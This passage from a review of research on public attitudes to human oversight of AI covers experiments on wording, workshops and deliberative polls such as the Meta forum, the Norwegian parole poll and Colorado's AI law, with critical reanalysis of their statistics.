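These results support a right of appeal more than constant supervision. For instance, a bank could let software decide every application and employ people only to hear complaints. Applicants would have someone accountable to them, and the bank would not have to pay an employee to watch a system that is nearly always right. But the people who hear complaints would need the power to reverse decisions, and the arrangement would do little for an applicant who never learns that the software made a mistake.

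### Some control over an imperfect algorithm

The idea that people want at least a little control over an algorithm draws heavily on experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published in 2018. Participants forecast students' performance and could earn more for accuracy. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model they knew to be imperfect. Many avoided the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, but far more chose it when they could adjust them. Nearly as many chose it when they could make only slight adjustments as when they could make larger ones, so they appeared to care more about having some control than about how much they had.

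This compromise may satisfy the supervisor without giving the patient much protection. It appeals to designers because a doctor who can move DocBot's risk score by only a few points will feel more involved and cannot make the score much less accurate. But when DocBot is badly wrong, which is when a patient most needs her, she can correct only a small part of the error.

The experiments also concern people who use an algorithm for their own work, such as loan officers. A loan applicant cannot adjust the score and may not care whether the officer can. People also don't always need control before they will rely on a machine. In the study by Bambauer and Risch, the Americans who chose a cheaper algorithm over a human could not adjust its decision. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, a review of economic experiments from 2020 to 2026, finds that the evidence challenges simple accounts of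 algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid algorithms after learning that they make mistakes.

### "AI", "algorithm" or "computer program"

Researchers have used many names for similar software, often without giving a reason. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, tested whether the choice of name affects people's answers. Each of their 622 participants, most of them British, read one of two stories about a worker named Chris. In one story, a system at a call centre evaluates his performance from recordings of his calls. In the other, a system at a factory assigns him a piece of machinery to check. Each version of a story used one of six names for the system or replaced it with "a manager". All versions said that no human intervened in the decision, which is odd in the versions with a manager.

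Participants rated their trust in the decision from 1 to 7. The table omits two names, "automated system" and "robot", whose scores fell within the range of the other four.

| Decision-maker in the story | Trust in evaluating Chris | Trust in assigning him a task |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 4.94 |
| Computer program | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Algorithm | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.60 |
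| A manager | 4.61 | 5.38 |

People trusted "artificial intelligence" and a "computer program" almost equally to evaluate Chris. They trusted an "algorithm" about 0.6 points more than "artificial intelligence", and a "sophisticated statistical model" about 1.2 points more. But they trusted the statistical model least to assign a task. The effect of a name depends on the decision, so a pollster can't correct for wording by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

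The task affected trust more than the system's name did. Trust in artificial intelligence was about 2.5 points higher for assigning work than for evaluating it, twice the largest difference between any two names. Trust in a manager was 2.1 points higher than trust in artificial intelligence for evaluating work, but only 0.4 points higher for assigning it.

Langer and colleagues reused the stories from an earlier experiment by Min Kyung Lee, who had found no significant difference in trust between an algorithm and a manager when they assigned work. The new experiment matched her result when the system was called a "computer program" or a "robot", but not with the other four names. Langer and colleagues conclude that the choice of name can decide whether a study appears to replicate. But Lee's result did not replicate even with "algorithm", the word she had used, so something besides wording,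 possibly only chance, must explain that difference.

In a separate study, Langer and colleagues asked 397 people what they associated with ten names for such systems. On a five-point scale, participants rated a "computer" as more controllable by humans (4.22) than a "computer program" (3.91) or "artificial intelligence" (3.52). They were also more likely to attribute human qualities, such as intentions, to artificial intelligence. The choice of name could plausibly affect oversight judgements, because a system that seems hard to control may seem to need closer supervision. But neither study measured how much supervision participants thought the systems should have.

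The same 397 people judged whether the system would do better or worse than a human at thirteen tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. The system's name made no significant difference to these judgments. Langer and colleagues suspect that the comparison made people think of every system simply as "not a human". If so, the results of the Swiss survey, which had people choose between human and AI decision-making, may depend less on the word "AI" than the results of polls that ask how much people trust AI.

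A description can also make a system sound human without changing its name, for example by saying what the system "knows" or "decides". In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), an experiment with 954 people, such language did not increase trust in fictitious AI products overall, and its effect varied with the kind of product. Dolan reports that giving AI financial advisers human-like names did increase trust in them. People may want to feel that somebody cares about them when they get financial advice.

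### Definitions, question order and answer options

Many surveys define AI before asking about it. Baumann and colleagues gave every Swiss respondent the same explanation. They could have measured how much it changed the answers by giving it to only a random half of the sample.

The wording of the answer options is also worth testing. Baumann and colleagues describe one of their four arrangements as an AI decision with "possible human intervention", but the option respondents saw promised that a human would always check. A borrower might accept an AI decision if a human always checks it, but not if a human only might. Researchers could show each version to half of a sample and compare how many people choose "human only".

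People's preferences can also depend on whether they see the options side by side. Yurrita and colleagues describe an experiment by Rosanna Nagtegaal on decisions about public employees. For complex tasks, participants preferred a combination of human and algorithm to a human alone when they could compare the two, but not when each participant saw only one arrangement. The Swiss respondents could compare all four arrangements, but a real loan applicant usually encounters only one and might care less about the difference than survey answers suggest.

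The order of questions may have affected the results of the rental experiment. Participants rated the decision-maker's ability, benevolence and integrity, and explained their ratings in writing, before they judged the fairness of the process. By then, they had spent several minutes thinking about whether a human was involved, which could have made it seem more important. In the loan experiment, participants judged fairness without first answering such questions, and the employee had no detectable effect. Asking half of the participants about fairness first would show whether the order contributed to the difference.

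### Effects large enough to change a headline

News reports usually give the share of people who trust or accept AI, rather than an average on a seven-point scale. The averages and standard deviations that Langer and colleagues published can be roughly converted into such shares. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the share of people giving a score of 5 or more would be approximately as follows.

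| Decision-maker in the story | Would trust it to evaluate Chris | Would trust it to assign him a task |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 3% | 65% |
| Computer program | 7% | 80% |
| Algorithm | 15% | 56% |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 27% | 54% |
| A manager | 54% | 86% |

Changing the task or replacing the system with a manager can turn a small minority who trust the decision-maker into a majority, but changing the system's name did not do so in this experiment. With each of the four names, most people would not trust the system to evaluate Chris, and most would trust it to assign him a task. The exact percentages are much less reliable because each group had only 40 to 48 people. A 15-point gap between two names could be due to chance, but the 24-point gap between "artificial intelligence" and "sophisticated statistical model" for evaluating Chris is harder to attribute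 to chance.

Wording is therefore more likely to distort trends than broad conclusions about which uses people accept. Baumann and colleagues asked the same questions in both waves, so wording cannot explain the Swiss rise in "human only" answers. But a polling firm that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "algorithm" in a question about trust could report a change of similar size even if nobody had changed their mind.

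## Workshops and brainstorming sessions

In a workshop, a few people spend hours on one subject, hear each other's arguments and sometimes try supervising an AI system, whereas survey respondents usually answer alone and within minutes. This makes workshops a good way to learn what people mean by oversight and why they want it. Workshops are much worse for measuring how much oversight people want, because few people take part and they influence each other.

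### Workers who expected to check everything

For *How Knowledge Workers Think Generative AI Will (Not) Transform Their Industries* (2023), Woodruff, Shelby and colleagues ran seven three-hour workshops with 54 American workers in July 2023. Each workshop had seven or eight people from one field: advertising, business communications, education, journalism, law, mental health or software development. Participants heard a presentation on generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. They then spent about ten minutes writing down changes they expected in their industry before discussing them, and later did the same for a policy on using generative AI at work.

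How much oversight AI needs came up in all seven groups, although nobody asked participants to rate it. Participants overwhelmingly thought that people would have to check most or all of what AI produced. They imagined AI drafting something and a person then approving or rejecting it, an arrangement called "human in the loop".

Participants' reasons varied by field. Lawyers vouch for the accuracy of what they submit to a court, and one recalled an attorney whose AI-written brief cited six opinions that did not exist. People in advertising and business communications worried about copyright and brand standards. Many participants would treat AI like another junior colleague and thought their existing procedures would be enough, since senior lawyers already review the work of junior ones and software developers review each other's code.

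One advertising worker expected AI to always need some kind of human oversight, "no matter how good the technology gets". That is a forecast, but the participants' experience was with the chatbots and image generators of mid-2023, which most had used lightly if at all. The presentation just before the discussion had also covered the risks of generative AI. The researchers used "overwhelming" to summarize a conversation, so it can't be converted into a percentage. In the later study of Microsoft developers, who answered in writing, developers accepted AI that acts without prior approval in about a quarter of responses. Woodruff and colleagues had one group per industry, so they could easily have missed such a minority among software developers.

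Participants also hoped AI would save them time, but having to check everything it produced would use up some of the time saved.

### Checking 82 exam answers in 20 minutes

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, had people try this kind of checking before asking what they needed. The twelve participants, in groups of three, came from computer science and psychology, and all had graded students' work before. OpenAI's o4-mini had already awarded points for 82 exam answers. The researchers told participants that university rules required a human to check the grading, and gave them 20 minutes to do it, less than 15 seconds per answer.

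Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their points with the AI's. All four groups later concluded that this was inefficient and that they could not have finished. They still had to read and assess every answer, and comparing the points added more work. Participants described feeling frustrated, bored or useless.

On reflection, participants proposed checking only some of the answers, such as unusual ones, those with zero or full points, and those of students who had narrowly failed. Some preferred to check whatever was easiest or most fun.

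The sample a supervisor checks determines which mistakes they find. One participant concentrated on answers with full points, which seemed efficient, but felt bad about taking points away from students. Another looked for students the AI might have failed by mistake, and had a better experience than the rest of the group. Students would probably prefer the second approach, but a university that wants accurate grades would need both.

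In a second session, the groups sketched a screen for doing this work. Faas and colleagues identified four needs from the discussions and sketches:

- **A clear role:** two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each answer, because such a button tempts people to grade everything again.
- **An understanding of the AI:** participants wanted to know how confident the system was and how it had reached its decision.
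- **A meaningful contribution:** one participant wanted to start with the answers on which the AI was least confident, "where they need me most".
- **Contact with others:** one group added a "Board of Shame" for sharing students' funniest answers, and another gave the AI the form of a dancing penguin.

Most of these would help meet the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues set out, such as having enough knowledge and the right intentions. The penguin might make those conditions harder to meet, since Faas and colleagues warn that people who relate to an AI system as a colleague may rely on it too much.

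The exercise suggests that people who begin by wanting to check everything may accept checking less once they have tried it. However, the deadline practically forced participants to check less, and they might have kept checking every answer given a whole afternoon. Faas and colleagues do not report how many grading errors participants caught, so it is unclear whether selective checking worked any better than checking everything. They also did not ask students, who might still want a person to read every exam.

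### Citizens' dialogues in Nigeria, Japan and Germany

People who do not supervise AI at work may think of oversight quite differently from those who do. *Initiating the Global AI Dialogues* (Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops held for members of the public in July and August 2024. The 30 participants in Nigeria, 23 in Japan and 23 in Germany formed 14 groups. The workshops lasted six hours in Nigeria and Germany, and three and a half in Japan.

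After trying out generative AI, each group chose education, public services or the arts and imagined that AI had become standard there. They wrote the likely consequences in a ring around this idea, then the consequences of those in further rings. When ideas ran low, a facilitator handed out cards about known risks. The groups voted on which consequences mattered most and rated how likely and serious they were. Finally, they described a desirable future and worked backwards to identify what measures it would require and who should take them.

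Ten of the 14 groups chose education, including all five in Nigeria. Every group kept generative AI in its desirable future, although the worksheet made clear that this was optional. The groups set conditions, most often that everyone should have access to AI and know how to use it. Some conditions were closer to oversight. Participants in Germany wanted a system for monitoring AI and ways to respond to errors and misuse, and those in Japan wanted clear accountability. Participants in both countries worried about people relying on AI too much.

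All the groups gave government and other political actors some responsibility for putting AI into use properly. They were mostly thinking about rules and institutions, whereas the knowledge workers had pictured a person checking each piece of work. The exercises encouraged this focus on rules and institutions, because participants were asked what a good future would require and who should bring it about. They were not asked how closely a teacher should supervise an AI tutor, so the exercises provide no evidence on that.

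In a survey at the end, only one participant, in Germany, thought no regulation was necessary. In Japan and Germany, about 70% favoured a combination of binding and voluntary rules. In Nigeria, 48% favoured that combination and 48% favoured binding rules alone.

Participants in different countries differed more on whom they would trust to make AI safe. An international institute run by experts was the most common choice in Germany (74%) and Japan (70%). In Nigeria, the most common choice was the companies that develop AI (72%), ahead of the institute (55%). Although 93% of Nigerian participants had little or no trust in their government institutions, 52% chose the government as one of the bodies they would trust with this task.

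In a country with 23 participants, each person accounts for about four percentage points. The participants were also volunteers who, on average, viewed AI favourably. The results are therefore better evidence of the range of concerns than of national opinion.

The project later grew to 284 people, with further workshops in India, Mexico and Bolivia and a second topic, facial processing, which includes facial recognition. *Anticipating Risks and Identifying Governance Measures for the Use of genAI* (Ullstein, Hohendanner and Grossklags, 2025) summarises the first results. Binding rules, alone or with voluntary ones, were supported by 93% of those who discussed generative AI and 96% of those who discussed facial processing. According to the paper, participants in the facial processing groups wanted to keep "society in the loop" through public dialogue and openness about how governments and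 companies make decisions. For a city using facial recognition, having an officer confirm each match would be neither necessary nor sufficient to meet that demand.

### Brainstorming about a chatbot and a kidney system

None of these workshops asked each participant how much oversight a particular system needs. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) came closer in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, by asking a question about oversight before and after each session. They mainly wanted to know whether an AI assistant helps teams produce a good impact assessment, which is a structured list of an AI system's benefits, its risks, and measures to reduce those risks.

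The evaluation consisted of ten workshops with 54 people, held in England in June and July 2025. Participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and many worked in or studied computing. Each team assessed one of two invented systems, playing the part of developers at the company that made it. Salieri was a chatbot that offered companionship and emotional support. ArcLight monitored patients' kidneys and helped decide who should receive a transplant.

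The teams used one of three methods:

- **Futures Wheel:** the team writes a trend in the centre, such as companion chatbots becoming mainstream, and asks what would happen next. An effect goes on the first ring only if everyone finds it plausible. The team repeats the question for each effect until it has filled three rings. The citizens' dialogues used a version of this method.
- **Empathy Mapping:** the team picks two people whom the system might affect, one easy to relate to and one not. For each, it writes down what the person sees, says, does, hears, thinks and feels.
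- **Free-form brainstorming:** the team starts with a blank canvas and writes down whatever comes to mind.

With every method, teams then labelled the effects as positive, negative or neutral, grouped them and proposed ways to reduce the risks. Only one team worked on each combination of system, method and AI assistance.

| System and method | People in the team without AI | People in the team with AI |
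|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, Futures Wheel | 4 | 5 |
| Chatbot, Empathy Mapping | 5 | 4 |
| Chatbot, free-form | 5 | 6 |
| Kidney system, Futures Wheel | 6 | 7 |
| Kidney system, Empathy Mapping | 5 | 7 |

The assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, appeared beside a shared digital whiteboard. On request, it offered hints, refined ideas, sorted notes into groups and looked up real incidents in which AI had caused harm. Fewer than a quarter of the final ideas came directly from it.

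For the chatbot, teams with the assistant listed 48% more benefits, risks and countermeasures than teams without it, and outside raters judged these better on most criteria. For the kidney system, the gain in quality was small. Govers and colleagues report a 22% gain in quantity, but their published counts (138 against 98) give 41%. The kidney teams with AI also had three more members in total, which would explain some of the difference.

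### Did the assistant change views on oversight?

Before and after the workshop, participants imagined being responsible for the system and answered five questions on a scale from 1 to 5:

1. How much control would they feel they had?
2. How anxious or uneasy would they feel?
3. How confident would they be in carrying out a risk assessment?
4. How likely is it that the system "would still require regular updates and oversight, even if perfectly designed and tested"?
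5. How comfortable would they be using the system or recommending it to a friend or relative?

The published averages are based on answers given after the workshop, adjusted for each person's earlier answer, education, AI expertise and view of their own ethics. The numbers in brackets are standard errors.

| Question | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidney system, with AI | Kidney system, without AI |
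|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2.89 (0.19) | 2.04 (0.13) | 1.99 (0.21) | 2.36 (0.21) |
| Anxiety | 1.77 (0.13) | 2.47 (0.27) | 2.71 (0.24) | 2.81 (0.26) |
| Confidence | 3.80 (0.21) | 3.03 (0.30) | 1.77 (0.26) | 2.00 (0.33) |
| Need for updates and oversight | 2.60 (0.13) | 2.52 (0.24) | 2.35 (0.32) | 2.51 (0.27) |
| Willingness to recommend | 2.74 (0.17) | 1.97 (0.30) | 2.58 (0.23) | 2.63 (0.25) |

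People who assessed the chatbot with AI help felt more in control, less anxious and more confident, and they were more willing to recommend it. The paper's table marks all four differences as statistically significant, although its discussion section reports only three. Views on oversight hardly differed. For the kidney system, none of the five differences was significant.

It is tempting to conclude that people can feel better about an AI system without thinking that it needs less oversight. The data are too imprecise for that. For the chatbot, the difference in the oversight rating was 2.60 − 2.52 = 0.08 points, and its standard error is:

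√(0.13² + 0.24²) ≈ 0.27

A rough 95% interval, taking 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, runs from about −0.5 to 0.6. This is the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. For the kidney system, the same calculation gives −1.0 to 0.7.

Half a point would be a substantial effect on the oversight rating, since the significant effects on the other four questions were between 0.70 and 0.85 points. But if the assistant changed the chatbot rating by half a point, a study with this level of precision would find a significant difference less than half the time, so the result is weak evidence of no effect. The loan experiment by Yurrita and colleagues had a much larger sample, so its finding of no effect is better supported.

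Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the participants as independent, and people who have just spent a workshop talking to each other may give similar answers. If the answers within a team of five had a correlation of 0.2, the standard error would grow by a factor of √(1 + 4 × 0.2) ≈ 1.34, and the interval for the chatbot would widen to about −0.6 to 0.8. There were only three chatbot teams with AI and three without, so one persuasive member could noticeably change a result.

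The same caution applies to the paper's main contrast, that AI help improved perceptions for the chatbot but not for the kidney system. The assistant's effect on how much control people felt they had clearly differed between the two systems, but its effect on anxiety may have been the same. It reduced anxiety by 0.70 points for the chatbot and 0.10 points for the kidney system, a difference of 0.60 with a standard error of about 0.46.

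### Results by method and over time

The brainstorming method made no significant difference to the oversight rating either. For the chatbot, the averages were 2.71 for the Futures Wheel, 2.41 for Empathy Mapping and 2.65 for free-form brainstorming. For the kidney system, they were 2.32 for the Futures Wheel and 2.47 for Empathy Mapping.

Teams that used Empathy Mapping for the chatbot felt more in control (3.17, against about 2.5 for the other methods) and less anxious. But only two teams used each method for each system, so the difference could come from the particular people in those teams. The control scores for the kidney system average 3.20 and 3.64 when Govers and colleagues group participants by method, but 1.99 and 2.36 when they group the same people by AI assistance, so at least one pair is almost certainly wrong. The oversight scores are consistent between the two groupings.

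Govers and colleagues asked their questions before and after the workshops but do not publish the earlier averages, so the size and direction of any change are unknown. An average of 2.5 afterwards could follow a discussion that changed many minds or none.

Publishing the earlier scores would only partly solve this, because every participant attended a workshop. Without a comparison group that didn't attend, which some deliberative polls include, researchers can't separate the effect of brainstorming from the effect of answering the same question twice. Comparing the teams can show what the AI assistant added to a workshop, but not what effect the workshop itself had.

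### What the oversight question measured

The question has problems that a larger sample would not fix. It combines updates with oversight, although a system can need one without the other. A participant might expect the chatbot to need monthly security updates but see no reason for anyone to monitor its conversations.

The rating also measures how likely a system is to need oversight, not how much oversight it needs. Someone who is certain that the kidney system needs a yearly inspection should answer 5, while someone who thinks there is an even chance that it needs a doctor to approve every decision might answer 3, even though the second person may want far more supervision.

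The averages are also odd because all four are below the midpoint of 3, which would mean that participants thought updates and oversight were fairly unlikely to be necessary. That is hard to believe, since people with a background in computing know that almost all software needs updates. Perhaps they took "perfectly designed and tested" literally and reasoned that a perfect system needs nothing more. If so, the question measured how they handled an unrealistic assumption.

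The comparison between the two systems raises the same doubt, because participants rated the need for oversight no higher for allocating kidneys than for a chatbot. The EU AI Act classes the kidney system as high-risk, so Article 14 would require human oversight, while the chatbot is in a lower category. In surveys, by contrast, people's answers depended heavily on the decision at stake. Participants may have seen no difference between the systems, but it seems more likely that the question did not capture the kind of oversight that other studies measure.

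The role-play could also have influenced the answers. Participants played the role of the system's developers and were told to look for risks that a development team could realistically address. One said afterwards that the workshop had shown how hard engineers try to reduce risks. A patient waiting for a kidney might trust those engineers less. None of the 14 people who used AI help to assess the kidney system worked in or studied health or the life sciences, so they also lacked clinical experience.

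### How participants wanted to use the assistant

Participants' comments about the brainstorming assistant are clearer evidence on oversight than their ratings. Govers and colleagues designed the tool in five earlier workshops with 28 other people. An early version posted its own ideas every five to seven minutes, which participants found intrusive and one called "patronising". The final version posted ideas only when someone asked.

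In the evaluation workshops, teams mostly turned to the assistant when they had run out of ideas or time. Several participants wanted to develop their own ideas first, and one objected that the tool was "teaching them not to think". But they were happy to let it sort notes, and suggested it could also transcribe and summarise the discussion. Like the Microsoft developers, they gave AI more freedom with tedious work than with work they considered their own.

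Govers and colleagues recommend that people keep the most control at the start of a session and let AI do more towards the end. This fits how the teams used the tool, but it is risky because a team is most likely to be in a hurry at the end, when it decides how to reduce the risks it has found. One participant noticed that when time was short, team members became "less critical of what the tool said".

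The paper also claims that changing the assistant to wait instead of interrupting reduced people's anxiety and increased their sense of control. The evidence for this is thin, because the two versions were used in separate sets of workshops with different purposes, and the measured differences in anxiety and control are between teams with the final version and teams with no AI.

### How a group can change its members' judgements

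Psychologists have long known that group discussions don't capture everything their members think. One reason is production blocking: only one person can speak at a time, and while the others wait, they may forget an idea or decide that it no longer fits. Another is evaluation apprehension, the fear of what others will think, which keeps people from voicing ideas that might seem foolish. Govers and colleagues mention both as weaknesses of free-form brainstorming and limited their teams to seven people partly to reduce blocking.

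Either effect could change an oversight judgement. If a team spends its first half hour on privacy, someone may never get to mention a wrongly rejected patient, and the system will seem to need less supervision than if they had. Fear of evaluation could make people call for more oversight, since a participant in a room full of lawyers may hesitate to suggest that nobody needs to review an AI-written contract. At the knowledge-worker workshops, the presence of observers, two videographers and Google researchers may have made people even more reluctant to say something that sounded careless.

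Group polarisation is the tendency of people who lean the same way to lean further that way after a discussion. They hear more arguments for the side most of them favour, and some want to show that they share the group's view. A team that mildly favours close supervision may strongly favour it afterwards.

An average over several teams can completely hide polarisation. Suppose three teams begin with average ratings of 2.0, 3.0 and 4.0 and end with 1.5, 3.0 and 4.5. Two teams have each moved half a point, in opposite directions, but the overall average is 3.0 both times. Researchers would need to compare each team's scores before and after the discussion to detect polarisation, but Govers and colleagues publish only averages across teams.

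The workshops took some precautions. Woodruff and colleagues had people write down their ideas before speaking, which protects against blocking and lets each person form a view first. In the citizens' dialogues, facilitators tried to give everyone equal time, and each participant filled in the surveys individually. The Futures Wheel could add to the pressure to agree, because an effect enters the first ring only if everyone agrees on it. One doubter can keep an unusual risk off the wheel, and a member who fears being that doubter may agree too readily.

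None of the four workshop studies isolated the effect of blocking, fear of evaluation or polarisation on oversight judgements. The comparison of brainstorming methods by Govers and colleagues comes closest, because structured methods are supposed to reduce blocking and fear of evaluation. For the chatbot, the oversight rating after free-form brainstorming was between the ratings for the two structured methods. The ratings were similar, but this does not show that these two effects are unimportant, because the researchers did not measure how long people waited to speak or how free they felt to speak.

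In a more direct test, everyone would rate the system privately, be randomly assigned to discuss it in a team or write about it alone for the same amount of time, and then rate it again. To separate the effects of blocking and of having an audience, some of the people working alone could have to wait for a signal before writing down each idea, while others could write freely but know that colleagues would read their answers.

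## Deliberative polls and citizens' juries

The brainstorming workshops had no comparison group, so they couldn't show whether discussion changed anyone's view of oversight. Deliberative polls usually have one, and they survey a sample of the public before and after participants read balanced material, discuss it in small groups and question experts. James Fishkin, director of the Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University, developed the method. Citizens' juries also give members of the public time and evidence, but they are smaller and end with a joint verdict.

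In several deliberative polls on AI, participants became more favourable to it. They also asked for safeguards, such as the right to approve an AI agent's action before it takes effect. There is much less evidence on how deliberation changes the amount of supervision people want.

### The steps of a deliberative poll

Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, describe a large example. In October 2023, the technology company Meta and the Stanford lab held a deliberative poll on AI chatbots in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. It went as follows:

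1. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 adults from its online panels. This was the first survey.
2. YouGov asked them whether they would like to join a series of online discussions, and 5,476 said yes.
3. The organisers invited 3,974 of these people and put the other 1,502 in a control group, which only answered the surveys.
4. Participants received briefing materials, vetted by an advisory committee, with 38 policy proposals and arguments for and against them.
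5. Over a weekend, participants discussed the proposals by video in small groups. Software managed the queue of speakers, nudged people who had not spoken and intervened if anyone was uncivil.
6. Each group agreed on questions for panels of experts with competing views.
7. Participants and controls answered a second survey. In the end, there were 1,545 participants and 1,108 controls.

The control group is meant to detect changes that would have happened anyway. If a scandal about chatbots had broken that week, both groups would have heard about it. But only 39% of the people invited to the discussions took part, while 74% of the controls completed the second survey. People who spend a weekend discussing chatbots may be unusually willing to change their minds, and the control group can't correct for that.

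The format avoids some of the problems of ordinary group discussions. Participants give their final answers in a survey, so they don't have to defend them in front of the group. The queue gives quiet people a turn, but it doesn't prevent production blocking.

### How researchers calculate the effect

In a Norwegian poll reported in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024) asked about three decisions: where to settle refugees, whom to invite to a meeting about returning to work after sick leave, and which prisoners to parole. They drew 24,001 people from the population and recruited 207 of them for two online events in 2022. Some participants discussed AI, while the others, who served as the comparison group, discussed carbon capture and storage (Arnesen, *Enhancing public sector AI*).

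Both groups rated how strongly they supported or opposed the authorities being open to using AI in parole decisions. The scale ran from 1 (oppose very strongly) to 7 (support very strongly). The study's appendix gives these averages:

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussed AI (118 people) | 3.58 | 4.49 | +0.90 |
| Discussed carbon capture (89 people) | 3.49 | 3.42 | −0.07 |

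The effect of deliberation is the change among participants minus the change in the comparison group:

0.90 − (−0.07) = 0.97

Participants thus moved almost a full point towards AI, from slightly opposed to slightly in favour. The same calculation gives 0.88 points for settling refugees and 0.80 for the sick-leave meetings. Parole had the least support of the three before and after, which fits the American and Swiss surveys.

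The group is too small to measure the effect precisely. The appendix also reports estimates from a statistical model, though the labels for parole and refugees appear to be swapped. The estimate that matches the parole averages is 1.00, with a standard error of 0.32, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.6 points, a range that excludes zero.

The Norwegian comparison group did more than the control group in the Meta forum. Like the participants, its members read a briefing, talked in small groups and followed an automated moderator's instructions, but on a different subject. An enjoyable day using software that works well might make people view AI more favorably. That would have affected both groups in Norway, but only the participants in the Meta forum.

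The poll does not show that Norwegians came to want less human supervision of AI. The question was whether the authorities should be open to using AI when deciding on parole, and it did not specify whether AI would advise or decide. Case managers currently assess parole in Norway, and some participants may have become more open to AI because they assumed that a case manager would still decide. Having participants choose from Baumann and colleagues' four answer options, from "AI only" to "human only", before and after deliberating would have shown whether they wanted less supervision.

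Random selection did not produce a fully representative group, because fewer than 1% of the people drawn took part. Among participants, 61% had higher education, compared with 36% of non-participants. Arnesen and colleagues found essentially the same effects after weighting the results by age, gender and county, but the weights did not correct for education.

### AI agents that ask for approval

The Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents came closer to addressing supervision. The Stanford lab ran this deliberative poll in November 2025 with 503 people from the United States and India, in collaboration with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured AI agents for low-risk tasks but were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were open to these riskier uses if agents had safeguards for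 privacy or user control, such as needing approval before finalising an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports the same pattern and adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

Both summaries describe the direction of opinion without giving ratings for each proposal. It is therefore unclear whether participants became more open during the forum or simply preferred agents with safeguards all along. An invented example shows the difference. Suppose participants had answered two questions about an agent that pays medical bills:

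| Invented share in favour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays without asking | 20% | 23% |
| The agent pays once the user approves | 60% | 63% |

Here, the approval step raises support by 40 percentage points and the deliberation raises it by only three. An organiser could truthfully report that people were more open to the agent when it had a safeguard, even though the discussions changed very little. Something like this may have happened at the forum. *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, by the Collective Intelligence Project, reports that around eight in ten respondents to an international survey that fed into the forum already preferred agents that ask permission in high-stakes settings.

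With final approval, the human in the loop is the customer. A bank can at least train the employees who approve its loans. A customer has no such training, although she knows better than anyone what she wants. She will probably notice if the agent is about to pay the wrong person, but she is much less likely to notice that it has misread her medical history.

Approval at the last moment can also come too late. An agent that shops for health insurance might compare forty plans, discard the best one by mistake and ask the customer to approve the second best. She can stop the purchase, but nothing on the screen gives her a reason to. If the agent asks for approval dozens of times a week, she may start to approve everything, which is another example of automation bias. The forum's participants endorsed a safeguard against agents acting without consent, but it may work less well against an agent's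 poor judgement.

Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, announced a second forum for later in 2026, with more companies and a broader scope. Its results do not appear to be public yet. The lab's call for papers for a July 2026 symposium listed only the 2025 forum among its earlier projects.

### Human review under Colorado's AI law

In October 2025, the Stanford lab held a deliberative poll on a right that people would use after a decision. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* started from a Colorado law on decision-making algorithms. The poll had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed AI in the workplace, healthcare and housing, consumer rights, and the legal duties of companies that develop or use AI.

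The law, which Colorado adopted in 2024, gave people three rights when a high-risk AI system contributed to a decision against them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, they could get a statement of reasons, correct their data and appeal for human review if feasible. For example, if a landlord's software rejected a tenant, she could learn why, fix an error in her rental history and ask for a person to look at her case.

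The lab's summary of the poll covers its design and topics but not the participants' ratings of human review. The sizes of the groups do show how large a shift the poll could detect. Suppose about half of each group supports a proposal, and people's first and second answers have a correlation of 0.5. The margin of error for the effect would be about:

- United States: 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 202 + 0.25 ÷ 273) ≈ 9 percentage points
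- Colorado: 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 52 + 0.25 ÷ 67) ≈ 18 percentage points

If deliberation raised support for human review by ten points in both groups, the increase would be barely statistically significant in the national group and not significant in the Colorado group. The Colorado group is therefore too small to show whether people who live under the law think differently from other Americans, unless the difference is very large.

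Appeals also involve a trade-off between human review and staff time that a one-line survey question doesn't show. Some companies and educational institutions warned that Colorado's 2024 law would force them to assign most of their staff to appeals, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*. If a university rejected 10,000 applicants with the help of software, a fifth of them appealed, and each review took half an hour, the reviews would take 1,000 hours of staff time. Someone who supports human review in a poll may or may not support it once they know this. Deliberative polls suit such questions well because participants see the arguments on both sides before answering.

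A good poll would also have separate questions on whether people want a chance to appeal and whether they want a human to hear the appeal. A participant who votes for "appeal for human review" may mostly want a second chance. In the loan experiment by Yurrita and colleagues, it made no significant difference who heard the appeal.

Colorado has since changed the rules the participants discussed. In March 2026, a working group proposed guaranteeing human review only to the extent that it is commercially reasonable. The replacement law, SB 26-189, exempts low-stakes or routine decisions, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). Participants in the agents forum drew a similar line between low-risk and high-risk tasks. According to a May 2026 comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, the bill also moved the start date to 1 January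 2027, and the state's attorney general did not plan to enforce the law before completing the detailed rules.

### Do users and non-users of AI converge?

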